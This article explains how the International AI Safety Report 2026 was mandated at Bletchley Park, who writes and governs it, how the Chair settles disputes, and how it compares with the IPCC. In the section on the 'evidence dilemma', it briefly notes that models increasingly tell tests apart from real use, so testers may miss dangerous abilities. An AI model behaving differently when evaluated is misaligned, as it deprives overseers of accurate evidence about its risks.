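# How the International AI Safety Report 2026 was mandated, written and governed

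## What the report is and who does what

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of scientific research on what advanced artificial intelligence can do, what risks it poses and how to manage those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and the UK government publishes it. The series originated at a November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, where governments agreed to support a shared scientific account of the subject. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared on 3 February 2026. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, and it draws on research published before December 2025.

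The report is an evidence synthesis, which means its writers gather existing studies, judge how far to trust each one, and set out what the studies together support, rather than running experiments or testing AI models themselves. The nearest thing to new research in the 2026 edition came from two outside bodies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wrote four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped produce forecasts of AI capabilities.

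Companies that build AI also write much of the literature on it. The report therefore marks a reference with an asterisk if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors are affiliated with such a company. Eighteen of the first twenty references have an asterisk. Most of those eighteen document particular products, and asterisks are much rarer towards the end of the list. But for facts about a specific commercial system, the writers often have few sources other than the company that made it.

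The International AI Safety Report 2026 makes no specific policy recommendations. For example, when it discusses societal resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, it says that AI developers bear only part of the potential cost of the risks and have limited incentives to pay for resilience. It leaves open whether policymakers should shift those incentives and how much of the cost governments should cover. But the same passage refers to a "funding gap", which comes close to recommending that somebody spend more.

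Three questions organise the text, one to a chapter:

1. What can general-purpose AI do now, and how might that change? This chapter explains how developers build the systems, where the systems succeed and fail, and what progress might look like by 2030.
2. What risks does it pose? The writers sort these into malicious use (crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems and loss of human control) and systemic risks (effects on jobs and on people's autonomy).
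3. How can people manage the risks, and how well do the methods work? The material runs from companies' own risk management to technical safeguards, models whose inner parameters anyone can download, and societal resilience.

Within the chapters, individual sections also set out what has changed since the previous edition, where evidence is missing and what difficulties policymakers face.

### General-purpose AI and frontier AI

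General-purpose AI can perform many kinds of task, whereas narrow AI does one job or a few similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. The most familiar general-purpose systems are the language models behind chatbots. Bengio and colleagues also include image and video generators, models that control robots, and AI agents, which use tools and pursue goals with little or no human oversight.

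The boundary of the category is partly a matter of judgement. The International AI Safety Report 2026 puts AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, in the category because researchers can adapt models of this type to other work, such as predicting how proteins interact.

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, so the systems that qualify change whenever a developer releases a better one. The governments at Bletchley Park asked for a report on frontier AI. The 2024 interim report covered only general-purpose AI, according to the summary that accompanies the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The 2026 edition also covers general-purpose AI, but its scope is narrower than the first edition's because it concentrates on "emerging risks", the ones that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

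### The series so far

The series comprises one interim report, two full editions and two short reports known as Key Updates.

| Publication | Date | Summit |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 |
| First edition | 29 January 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | None |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | None |
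| 2026 edition | 3 February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit, February 2026 |

The report's schedule has followed summits from the start. In a UK government press release in early 2024, Bengio said the report would help inform meetings that South Korea and France planned to hold later that year. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures*, which set the rules for producing the report, accordingly called for one publication in the second quarter of 2024 and another in the fourth. The French summit took place in February 2025 instead. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page, the full report came out at the end of January, in time for the organisers to present it in Paris. A year later, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report also linked the second edition to the Indian summit in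 *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

The Key Updates were not tied to a summit. The first covered new AI capabilities and what they meant for biological risks, cyber security and human oversight of AI. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered technical safeguards and risk management.

Older documents use other names for the series. The UK government announced it at Bletchley Park as the "State of the Science Report". In February 2024 the government renamed it the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety, as IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, reported at the time. The first edition, in January 2025, was the first to use the present title. The contact address in the 2026 edition still contains the words "AI State of Science".

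### Who does what

Six groups of people have a hand in the text.

- The Chair, Bengio, has ultimate responsibility for the report and the final say on its scope, its writers and its wording.
- The writing team, more than 30 people under the lead writers Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, drafts the text.
- The Senior Advisers are prominent researchers, among them the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who advise on the report and review the full draft.
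- The Expert Advisory Panel advises the Chair on content, and its members are the nominees of 29 countries, the European Union (EU), the OECD and the United Nations (UN), by the count of Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
- Outside reviewers comment on drafts, some as specialists in a subject and others on behalf of companies and civil society organisations.
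- The Secretariat runs the process, with staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

The writing team drafts each chapter from published research, and specialists from outside the team review it. Once the chapters are combined into a single draft, the Expert Advisory Panel, the Senior Advisers and reviewers from industry and civil society send comments, while the Secretariat handles the logistics. The writers, chapter leads, lead writers and Chair take up the comments they think appropriate. No reviewer can insist on a change, including government nominees and AI companies. Bengio settles the final wording, and the UK government publishes the report.

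Australia appears in more than one of these roles in the 2026 edition. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* page names Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency CSIRO, as the country's representative on the Expert Advisory Panel, a seat he held through government nomination. Four Australian organisations, the Gradient Institute, Old Ways New, Harmony Intelligence and Good Ancestors Policy, contributed on their own behalf as civil society and industry reviewers.

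### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say the report is meant to help policymakers through an "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. A government that acts before the science is firm may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may face serious harm without adequate safeguards.

The evidence is limited for several reasons. Effects on a whole society take time to measure. When the 2026 edition went to press, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, but systematic data on the frequency and severity of most of the harms it covers remained limited. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold information. Tests before release provide evidence sooner, but their results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The report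 calls this the "evaluation gap". It had also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

Biological weapons are perhaps the clearest case. In 2025, several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing such weapons. The tests did not show that they would, and researchers still struggle to judge how far material obstacles would stop a novice who had good instructions. The companies still released the models, but added safeguards without waiting for proof of the danger.

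Employment presents the same problem, with less agreement about what to do. The early evidence in the 2026 edition showed no effect on total employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for the losses, while others think widespread automation could cut employment and wages significantly. A government that redesigned its labour policy on this evidence might prepare for the wrong problem, but if it waited for economists to agree, it might act only after many people had lost their jobs.

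The 2026 edition describes the dilemma of whether to act early or wait slightly differently in different sections. In the executive summary and the glossary, acting early risks ineffective or unnecessary regulation, while waiting risks serious harm. That framing favours acting early. Only the introduction adds that early measures could themselves be harmful, which makes the two sides more even.

A synthesis can separate the risks that researchers understand fairly well from those they do not, though it cannot make evidence arrive sooner. Bengio and colleagues count harms from AI-generated media and from cybersecurity vulnerabilities among the better-documented risks. The evidence for risks that depend on future capabilities comes from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. The report concentrates on emerging risks because the dilemma is most severe where scientific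 understanding is weakest, so much of it covers questions on which there is the least evidence to synthesise.

The writers face the same delay as the policymakers. The 2026 edition came out about two months after its cut-off for evidence and a year after the first edition. During that year, by the writers' estimate, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from those that take a person under 10 minutes to those that take about half an hour. The Key Updates were a response to this. Bengio wrote in the foreword to the first update (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025) that significant changes can happen within months, and sometimes weeks. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl made the same argument to a wider public in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published the day that update came out.

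A similar argument has since appeared at the United Nations. On 1 July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body that the General Assembly created in 2025, released a preliminary report. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned in a press release that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. As Xinhua reported it, the warning covers only the danger of waiting. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, so it did not reach the view independently.

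## The mandate from the Bletchley Park summit

The report's mandate is based on a few short texts from the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The governments there agreed to support a single report on frontier AI, and the UK chose its Chair and supplied its staff. The series, including the 2026 edition, depends on later agreements.

### From the proposal to the statement

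A week before the summit, Rishi Sunak, then the UK Prime Minister, said he would propose a "State of AI Science" report. A global panel would publish it, and the governments and organisations at the summit would choose the panel's experts. He argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) that governments had no shared understanding of AI's risks, and that any understanding they reached would have to evolve with the technology. He modelled the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research and whose member governments approve its summaries line by line.

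On 1 November the countries at the summit agreed the Bletchley Declaration. Its text, in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), does not mention a report. The closest passage is a joint agenda on frontier AI, in which the countries undertook to build a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks and to sustain it as AI capabilities increase. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, so that policymakers would have the best available science, but neither commitment required governments to commission a report.

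The report is first mentioned in a one-page UK government statement of 2 November 2023, *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks*. The statement is headed "Statement by the Chair", meaning the UK as chair of the summit, not Bengio. The government wrote that the countries represented at Bletchley Park had agreed to support the development of an "international, independent and inclusive" report as part of their commitment in the Declaration.

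The countries wrote the Declaration jointly, in the first person plural, whereas the statement is the host's account of what the others had agreed. The countries' names appear only in an editor's note about who was represented. There is still little reason to doubt the account, because three months later the advisory panel had 32 members, according to the UK government's press release *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* (1 February 2024).

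Sunak's plan had also changed by the time the UK issued the statement. He had proposed that a panel of government nominees would publish the report, but under the statement a Chair and a group of academics would produce it and the panel would only advise them. In his closing remarks that day, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) still described a panel that would publish a report, and said that "the whole international community" had agreed to it. The speech therefore suggests that governments had more control over the report than the statement gave them.

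### What the countries did and what the UK did

The countries agreed to support the report. Sunak added that every country had committed to nominate experts, with the backing of the UN Secretary-General. The statement describes a panel of countries' representatives but contains no explicit commitment to nominate experts.

The fullest official account of the summit, the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), reports that the countries "agreed to support" the report and "welcomed the UK's initiative" to deliver it, and that their digital ministers committed to working together on it. A week later, the technology minister Paul Scully told Parliament in a written statement, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), that all the countries in attendance had welcomed the UK's initiative. Welcoming another government's initiative is a weaker act than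 setting up a joint one, but it is probably the better description because the UK took all the practical steps.

The UK proposed the report, and its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned Bengio to chair it. It also committed to setting up the Secretariat. Bengio, who then directed the Montreal institute Mila, said in its announcement, *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, that he was honoured that the UK government had appointed him. The founding texts record no vote on the Chair and no list of candidates.

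The UK also owns the report. The production rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) placed both versions of the first report under Crown copyright, which belongs to the British state. The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues also carries a Crown ownership notice, but its licence lets anyone reuse the text.

### What the statement fixed

The UK government set these terms in the statement of 2 November:

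- The report would cover the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, with a "narrowly defined scope" of reviewing the latest research.
- It would summarise existing research and identify priorities for further work, without producing new material.
- It would make no policy or regulatory recommendations, but would help to inform policy within countries and between them.
- It would come out before the next AI Safety Summit.
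- It would complement the work of the UN, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative, and its analysis would inform the UN's advisory body on AI.

Both full editions have followed the ban on recommendations and relied on existing research. The deadline was only partly met, since the interim report was ready before the next summit, in Seoul, but the first full edition was not.

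The Declaration defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, together with some narrow AI systems whose capabilities could cause harm. The reports leave out the narrow systems. The first edition also went well beyond frontier AI to cover bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

The 2026 edition dropped those four subjects and supports its narrower focus by quoting the Declaration on the safety risks that arise at the frontier. It acknowledges that the Declaration also recognised wider concerns, including human rights, fairness and privacy. The Declaration could therefore justify either a broad report or a narrow one. The statement of 2 November required a narrow one, so the 2026 edition is closer in scope to the original terms than the first edition was.

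### What the statement left open

Neither founding text is a treaty. The Declaration uses the words "affirm" and "resolve", and the statement uses "agreed to support". Neither obliged governments to adopt the report's findings or respond to them. The statement also set out no procedure for governments to approve the report, which left the UK free to give the Chair the final say.

The statement includes no budget either. The only resource anyone promised was the Secretariat, which the UK offered "as the host of this AI Safety Summit". The UK held that role for two days, and the statement doesn't cover who would provide the staff once another country was hosting, or where the report would be permanently based.

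The statement is ambiguous about whether the report would be published once or repeatedly. It refers throughout to one report, due before one summit, but the stated purpose includes sustaining a shared understanding "as capabilities continue to increase", which a single publication could hardly do. Sunak called it the "inaugural report" the same day, so the British side at least expected others. Bengio's appointment had no end date, and the statement gives no method for choosing a successor.

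### How many countries

The statement of 2 November lists 29 countries and the European Union, which official documents often refer to as the "30 nations" at Bletchley Park. Nine of the countries are in Europe (the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Ireland, Switzerland and Ukraine) and eight in Asia and the Pacific (China, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Singapore, the Philippines and Australia). Five are in the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Chile), four in the Middle East, counting Türkiye (the others are Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates), and three in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda). In a note below the list, the UK government explained that "countries" includes international organisations acting within their powers, and "30 nations" is accurate only on that reading.

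The Declaration's list is one shorter because it omits Mexico. This explains why Scully gave Parliament a figure of 28 governments, which excludes the EU. New Zealand, which is on neither list, joined the Declaration on 23 October 2024.

The advisory panel's total of 30 is made up differently. The panel list of July 2025, in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, has seats for 30 countries, not counting the EU: the 29 from Bletchley Park and New Zealand. The government describes them as the nations it invited to the summit, which suggests that New Zealand was invited but did not attend. The rules of February 2024 give a third figure, 31 nominees from nations "present" at the summit, which probably includes both the EU and New Zealand.

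| List | Countries | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28 | EU |
| Statement on the report, 2 November 2023 | 29 (the 28 and Mexico) | EU |
| Advisory panel, July 2025 | 30 (the 29 and New Zealand) | EU, OECD, UN |

Some accounts give a higher number of countries. The UK government's press release for the first edition, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, states that "more than 30 countries" had mandated the report. None of the lists supports that figure. The total passes 30 only if one counts organisations as countries, and two of the three organisations on the panel, the OECD and the UN, were not on the Bletchley lists.

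### How one report became a series

Planning for later reports began on 1 February 2024, when the UK government published the rules. The Secretariat was to explore options for reports beyond 2024, aiming to announce a plan before the second version of the first report came out.

The rules' sections on the Chair, the writers and the panel applied only to the two versions of the first report, and the government was supposed to review and update the rules before any further reports. It does not appear to have published a revised version before the 2026 edition. In July 2025, the UK government updated *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the web notice that accompanies the rules, to say that a second publication would build on the first. The only change listed in the notice's update log is to the list of panel members, and the description of the rules still matches the 2024 text.

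The title that replaced "State of the Science" that same day was the first to mention safety. The UK government called the change a rebranding and gave no reason. By May the title had changed again, and the interim report was called the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), an annex to the leaders' declaration at the Seoul summit, used the present name that same month, eight months before it appeared on a cover.

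In that annex, the leaders of ten countries and the EU affirmed their intention to promote common scientific understanding through assessments "such as the International AI Safety Report", and to use those assessments to guide and align their policies "where appropriate". Ministers from a larger group went further the next day. In a statement reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they noted the interim report, looked forward to the final one and resolved to work together "to advance future evidence-based reports on AI risk".

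This statement comes closest of the summit texts to an agreement on a series of reports, and the ministers made the commitment in their own words rather than through the host's account. The commitment is still loose, because they did not say that future reports would have the same Chair or Secretariat, or even belong to this series. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU joined the statement, but Brazil, China and Ireland, which had attended the Bletchley Park summit, did not.

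The UK government announced the practical arrangements on 29 January 2025, the day the first edition, by Bengio and colleagues, came out. It wrote on the edition's publication page that it had agreed with "participating countries" to keep providing the Secretariat until the report had a suitable long-term international home, and that Bengio would continue as Chair for 2025. It did not name those countries there or reproduce the agreement. France, which was about to host the next summit, supported continuing the report. Its AI minister, Clara Chappaz, said in the UK government's press release that the work "must be perpetuated in the long term".

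The Paris summit, two weeks later, added nothing to the mandate. Its final statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), does not name the report. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety, but the scientific body they backed was the planned UN panel. The UK, whose government ran the report's Secretariat, and the United States did not sign the statement, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Part of the UK's objection was that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance.

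Work on the second edition started that month anyway. Bengio and colleagues date its planning phase from February to July 2025. By July, governments were nominating their members of the panel, though Australia and the Philippines had not yet done so.

It is less clear what extended Bengio's term. The January 2025 announcement covered only that year, but the 2026 edition came out on 3 February 2026 with Bengio as Chair. The UK government does not appear to have published an extension. In November 2025, Bengio was still speaking as Chair in *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, a release carried by the Australian news agency AAP, and he expected the second edition in early 2026. Perhaps the government meant "for 2025" to cover the report prepared during that year. Nearly all the work would then fall within the term, since the writers stopped taking in new research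 in December. On a stricter reading, his appointment ended about a month before the report was published.

### Whether the nations mandated the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues describe the series as "mandated by the nations attending the AI Safety Summit" in the abstract of the 2026 edition, but the wording varies elsewhere in the edition. Bengio's foreword describes the report as building on a mandate from world leaders, and the executive summary says the governments at the summit "initiated" it. The section about the report uses more careful wording, saying that the series "was created following" the summit.

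The word "mandate" appears in neither the Declaration nor the statement of 2 November. In May 2024 the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* still described the interim report as research "supported by over 30 nations". By January 2025 official descriptions included the word "mandate". Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, connected the two descriptions in a letter sending the first edition to a parliamentary committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the report delivered on the mandate of the 30 nations at the summit, which had "agreed to support" its development, and that the UK had commissioned it.

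The first edition had a mandate from Bletchley Park, in the sense that a group including both China and the United States gave political backing to a report of this kind. The Bletchley texts also cover the 2026 edition's subject, its method and its lack of policy recommendations. But nobody at the summit agreed to a second full report, or to a Chair who would still be in post in 2026. The authority for both comes from the ministers' resolution at Seoul and the agreement that the UK announced in January 2025.

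Of the 29 countries at Bletchley Park, all but the United States have a nominee on the 2026 panel. They include Brazil, China and Ireland, which did not join the Seoul ministers' statement. These nominations are better evidence of continuing support than any of the summit texts, because each government had to act to make one. But a nomination shows only that a government agreed to take part, not that it ordered the report or accepts its conclusions. Bengio and colleagues come closer to describing this in their disclaimer, where they write only of the governments that "have supported its development".

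## The Chair's powers and how disagreements are settled

A government that nominates someone to the Expert Advisory Panel can influence the report but cannot block any part of it. The Chair makes the final decisions, under rules that the UK government published on 1 February 2024 as the report's "principles and procedures". The rules' 33 numbered paragraphs cover the report's aims and principles, its timing, the people who produce it and, in the last three, what happens when panel members disagree.

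### What the Chair decides

The Chair has "final decision-making authority" over the report's scope, its content, including the final wording, and the composition of the writing group. The Secretariat can advise him on the choice of writers. He also appoints the Senior Advisers and presides over the panel's meetings, so he leads the discussion of his own draft. The rules provide no appeal against his decisions and no way to remove him.

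Control of scope is probably the most important of these powers, because panel members can correct the text only on subjects the report covers. In the interim report, Bengio wrote that he was confident he had been right to cover only general-purpose AI. He also wanted the next report to say more about AI's environmental effects and the "AI Divide", the unequal access to AI's benefits around the world. The first edition had sections on the environment and on the global divide in AI research, but the 2026 edition has neither. Bengio wrote in its foreword that the narrower focus followed "extensive consultation", and he had earlier thanked the panel for helping to shape the interim report's scope. Panel members had some say, but the rules left the decision to him.

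The final say over content also lets the Chair respond quickly to late developments. Writing for the first edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before the edition came out on 29 January 2025, OpenAI released early test results for o3, a model that did much better than its predecessors on difficult tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio responded with a note in the first person, which the UK government printed at the front of the edition. He wrote that the trends behind the results could have "profound implications for AI risks", but that there was no evidence yet of o3's real-world effects. The label "Chair's note" separated his judgement from the text the other contributors had worked on.

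According to the 2026 edition, the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content, under the Chair's leadership, and both earlier reports have nearly the same sentence. The rules, however, give that discretion to the Chair alone. The two accounts are compatible if the writers normally decide together and Bengio decides when they cannot agree, though neither the rules nor the reports describe that arrangement.

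The rules limit how a Chair should use these powers. Reports must stay neutral on policy, cite only high-quality sources, acknowledge the limits of the evidence, state where experts agree, and present disagreements objectively. But the rules give only the Chair the job of deciding whether a draft meets these standards.

### The dispute procedure

The procedure for disputes has four steps:

1. The panel meets at least twice while a report is in preparation, and its members comment on drafts. The Chair and the Secretariat try to bring the members to a consensus on the content.
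2. If the members still disagree after the meetings, the Chair makes the final decision.
3. The panel receives a near-final version of the report.
4. Members who still disagree may have their views noted in the report, in footnotes or an appendix.

The rules do not define consensus, and the panel does not vote. Whether one member objects or 20 do, the Chair decides and the objectors may add a note. In practice, he would find it much harder to overrule 20 members, because the report is supposed to provide an internationally shared account of the science.

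Panel members' right to publish an objection in a footnote gives them some bargaining power, even though the footnote cannot alter the text. An objection from a government's nominee would be awkward for the Chair, who may prefer to change a few words. Senior Advisers, writers and reviewers from companies can complain to the Chair, but the rules entitle only panel members to a footnote.

### An objection to one sentence

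The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues reports signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Suppose a panel member had objected to this claim because employment figures in her country showed no fall.

She would raise the point at a panel meeting or in written comments. The Secretariat would collect it with the other members' comments and coordinate any edits. The easiest solution would be to add a qualification, for instance that the evidence came from only a few countries. The rules would support that request, because reports must acknowledge the limitations of their evidence. If she could also cite good research that found no effect, the writers would have to describe the disagreement in the main text, where policymakers are more likely to see it than in an appendix.

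Now suppose she wanted the sentence removed, while other members thought it important. Bengio and the Secretariat would look for wording that everyone could accept. If they found none, Bengio would decide, and he might well keep the sentence because several studies supported it.

The sentence would then appear in the near-final version. She could accept it, or ask for a note recording that the member nominated by her country considered the evidence too weak. The rules do not specify who would write the note, how long it could be or whether the writers could reply to it. She could not delay publication. Her government could withdraw her from the panel, since countries decide whether to take part, but that would not remove the sentence.

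### The dissents on record

Only the interim report, of the three reports, has a separate section for dissents, a page headed "Differing views". Both of its two entries came from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member of the panel, who then worked at Science Foundation Ireland, a research funding body. The other 31 members at the time either had no remaining objections or chose not to publish them.

In his first entry, Seoighe called the report's tone "excessively negative". He accepted that the report described the future of AI as undecided. But he thought its language could suggest that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this might weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

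In the other entry, he asked for future reports to assess how generative AI affects areas of society such as education, the information people receive and democratic processes, and which regulatory approaches could reduce the risks. He also wanted the reports to cover human rights assessments done before developers build and release AI systems, and called the absence of these assessments a significant omission.

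Neither entry disputes a particular finding. Seoighe objected to emphasis and coverage, and such objections are harder to settle by citing a study and depend more on the Chair's judgement.

He seems to have had some success. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), an interview published the day after the first edition, Seoighe said that Ireland had raised objections about human rights in earlier drafts and that the team in the UK had addressed them in later ones. He described a modest aim, which was to make sure the report referred to the effects on individuals and their rights. But the first edition has no section on human rights. Seoighe also said that Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin, had joined the core writing group, although the published list names her as a Senior Adviser.

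The tone also changed slightly. The first edition says near the start that AI helps people and organisations to be more effective in most applications, which the corresponding part of the interim report does not say. It is impossible to tell whether Seoighe's complaint prompted the addition. By then he was explaining that the report focused on risk because its purpose was to ask what could go wrong.

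If Seoighe's account of the Irish case is right, a government's nominee influenced the content of the first edition, by Bengio and colleagues. The claim on its publication page that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" would then be too strong. It would be more accurate to say that no government controlled the content.

Neither full edition has a section of differing views. In both, reference material such as the glossary comes directly after the conclusion. The rules also allow dissents in footnotes, so the lack of an appendix does not quite prove that nobody recorded a dissent.

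| Report | Section of differing views | What the contributors wrote together |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Two entries, both from the Irish member | They "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" |
| First edition, January 2025 | None | They "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" |
| 2026 edition | None | They "differ on some points" |

The joint statements show that not everyone agreed, so there must be another explanation. Perhaps Bengio and the writers dealt with the objections in the text, as they seem to have done for Ireland. Members may also have decided that a footnote was not worth the trouble, particularly since the disclaimer already states that the report does not represent their governments' views. The joint statements are less useful to a policymaker than the Irish entries, because they do not identify who disagreed or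 about what.

### Whether the rules covered the 2026 edition

No revised rules appear to have been published before the 2026 edition, but in July 2025 the UK government's web notice still described the procedure for dissenting views.

Of the published rules, only the aims and general principles, including neutrality on policy, apply to every report. The rules on the Chair's final say, his power to appoint writers, the panel's minimum of two meetings and the right to record a dissent apply only to the first report. So on a literal reading, no published rule gave Bengio the last word on the 2026 edition.

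The Chair and the panel probably kept following the 2024 rules by custom. The 2026 edition repeats that the Chair has ultimate responsibility, and it has the same main bodies: a panel, Senior Advisers and a Secretariat. It also had chapter leads and reviewers from industry and civil society, whom the 2024 rules do not mention. Its account of the process describes who reviewed the draft, but not how the Chair settled disputes or whether panel members could publish their objections. The interim report had cited the rules on this.

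Bengio's authority was in little doubt, since the UK had commissioned him and every participating government knew how the first edition had worked. The gap mattered more to panel members, because a member who wanted to publish a dissent in 2026 could have cited the web notice but no rule that clearly applied.

### How the IPCC settles its text

Sunak's model for the report was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). When the UK government announced the rules, it said they drew on best practice at bodies such as the IPCC. Bengio (2024), in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, also described the report as inspired by the IPCC. In both processes, scientists review existing research and governments nominate experts, but the powers given to governments are very different.

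Government nominees comment on the draft of the International AI Safety Report, including its summary, and the Chair decides what to do with their comments. By contrast, at the IPCC, scientists write assessment reports and a summary for policymakers, and delegates from the member governments go through the summary line by line and must agree on every sentence. The scientists attend to check that the wording still matches the chapters. The governments accept the chapters as a whole, without negotiating each line.

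The IPCC and the AI report also differ in how writers are chosen and who sets the scope. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how governments and organisations nominate potential IPCC authors, and a bureau of experts then selects from the nominees, considering geography, gender and discipline as well as expertise. Governments also help to set the scope of IPCC reports. For the AI report, governments nominate the advisers, while Bengio chooses the writers and sets the scope.

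The IPCC also has more ways to record disagreement. Authors who cannot agree use standard terms tied to ranges of probability and may set out alternative interpretations. According to Bommasani, authors and reviewers can have their dissents attached to an IPCC report, whereas under the 2024 rules for the AI report only panel members can.

Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who has worked on all three AI reports, thinks the report should remain a synthesis of evidence rather than become an equivalent of the IPCC. He considers it the best synthesis available for AI policy and would not expand its role, because it already takes more than a hundred people many months. He would give NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, the separate job of forming a scientific consensus, in which researchers work through their disagreements until they reach general agreement. The report's rules for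 settling disputes use "consensus" differently, to mean that the panel members accept the text. Government nominees could all accept a sentence about a question on which scientists disagree, provided that it described the disagreement fairly.

### Speed and independence against commitment

Speed is the most obvious argument for leaving the text to a Chair. By Bommasani's count, the IPCC has produced six assessment reports in 37 years, about one every six years. Bengio and the writers produced an interim report and two full editions in about 27 months, counting from his appointment in November 2023. An AI assessment that took six years would describe systems that developers had already replaced several times.

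But line-by-line approval accounts for only part of the IPCC's slowness. The approval session usually lasts a week or two, after governments have had some weeks to comment on the final draft. Most of the time goes on writing and several rounds of review. Governments could in principle approve a three-page summary of the AI report line by line, adding a month or two to the process. That delay would be a serious drawback for a report whose evidence was about two months old on publication, but it would not turn a one-year process into a six-year one.

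Independence is a better argument for the present system. When every government must agree, any one of them can hold out for weaker wording, and governments' positions on AI can change faster than the science. Bommasani compares what two American vice presidents said at AI summits. In 2023 Kamala Harris promised to address the "full spectrum of AI risk", while in 2025 JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. If the United States had held a veto over the summary, the same evidence might have needed different wording in each year. Bengio wrote in his forewords to the interim report and the first edition that it was important to him that the UK had agreed to the scientists' "complete independence".

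The case for government approval is that a government that has negotiated a summary sentence by sentence will find it hard to dispute the science later, and its officials will know what the text contains. IPCC reports have fed into the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, in which governments set targets for emissions and warming. A government can ignore the AI report without contradicting anything it has signed. The 2026 edition further distances governments from its contents by stating that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and endorses no particular policy or regulatory approach.

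The panel creates a weaker commitment. According to the UK government's panel list of July 2025, members are expected to share and promote the findings in their own countries. Many are well placed to do so because they work in ministries or advise governments. The first edition's publication page also states that the Chair and the panel had agreed the rules, so the members accepted that Bengio could overrule them.

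The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, proposed dividing the work between two bodies. The UN would run a broad assessment over several years, with the wide participation that gives its work legitimacy. A separate international body, led mainly by independent scientists, would report every year on only the risks of advanced AI. The endowment thought a purely technical process inside the UN might dilute the material on risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from including every country. It wanted the annual report to resemble the UK-led one, but with more of the world taking part. The endowment made this proposal before either full edition came out, but it later reviewed drafts of both, so it is not wholly detached.

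On balance, the Chair's final say suits a report that must come out every year on a subject with thin evidence. Line-by-line approval is most valuable when governments are about to negotiate binding targets and need an agreed set of facts. None of the summits that received the AI report involved such negotiations. If governments began negotiating an AI treaty, they would have a much better reason to want a summary they had all approved.

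### Bengio's career and other posts

Because so much is left to the Chair, the choice of person matters more than it does at the IPCC. Few people could have matched Bengio's standing with the researchers whose work the report assesses. He is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's general-purpose AI. The UK government has called him the most cited computer scientist in the world.

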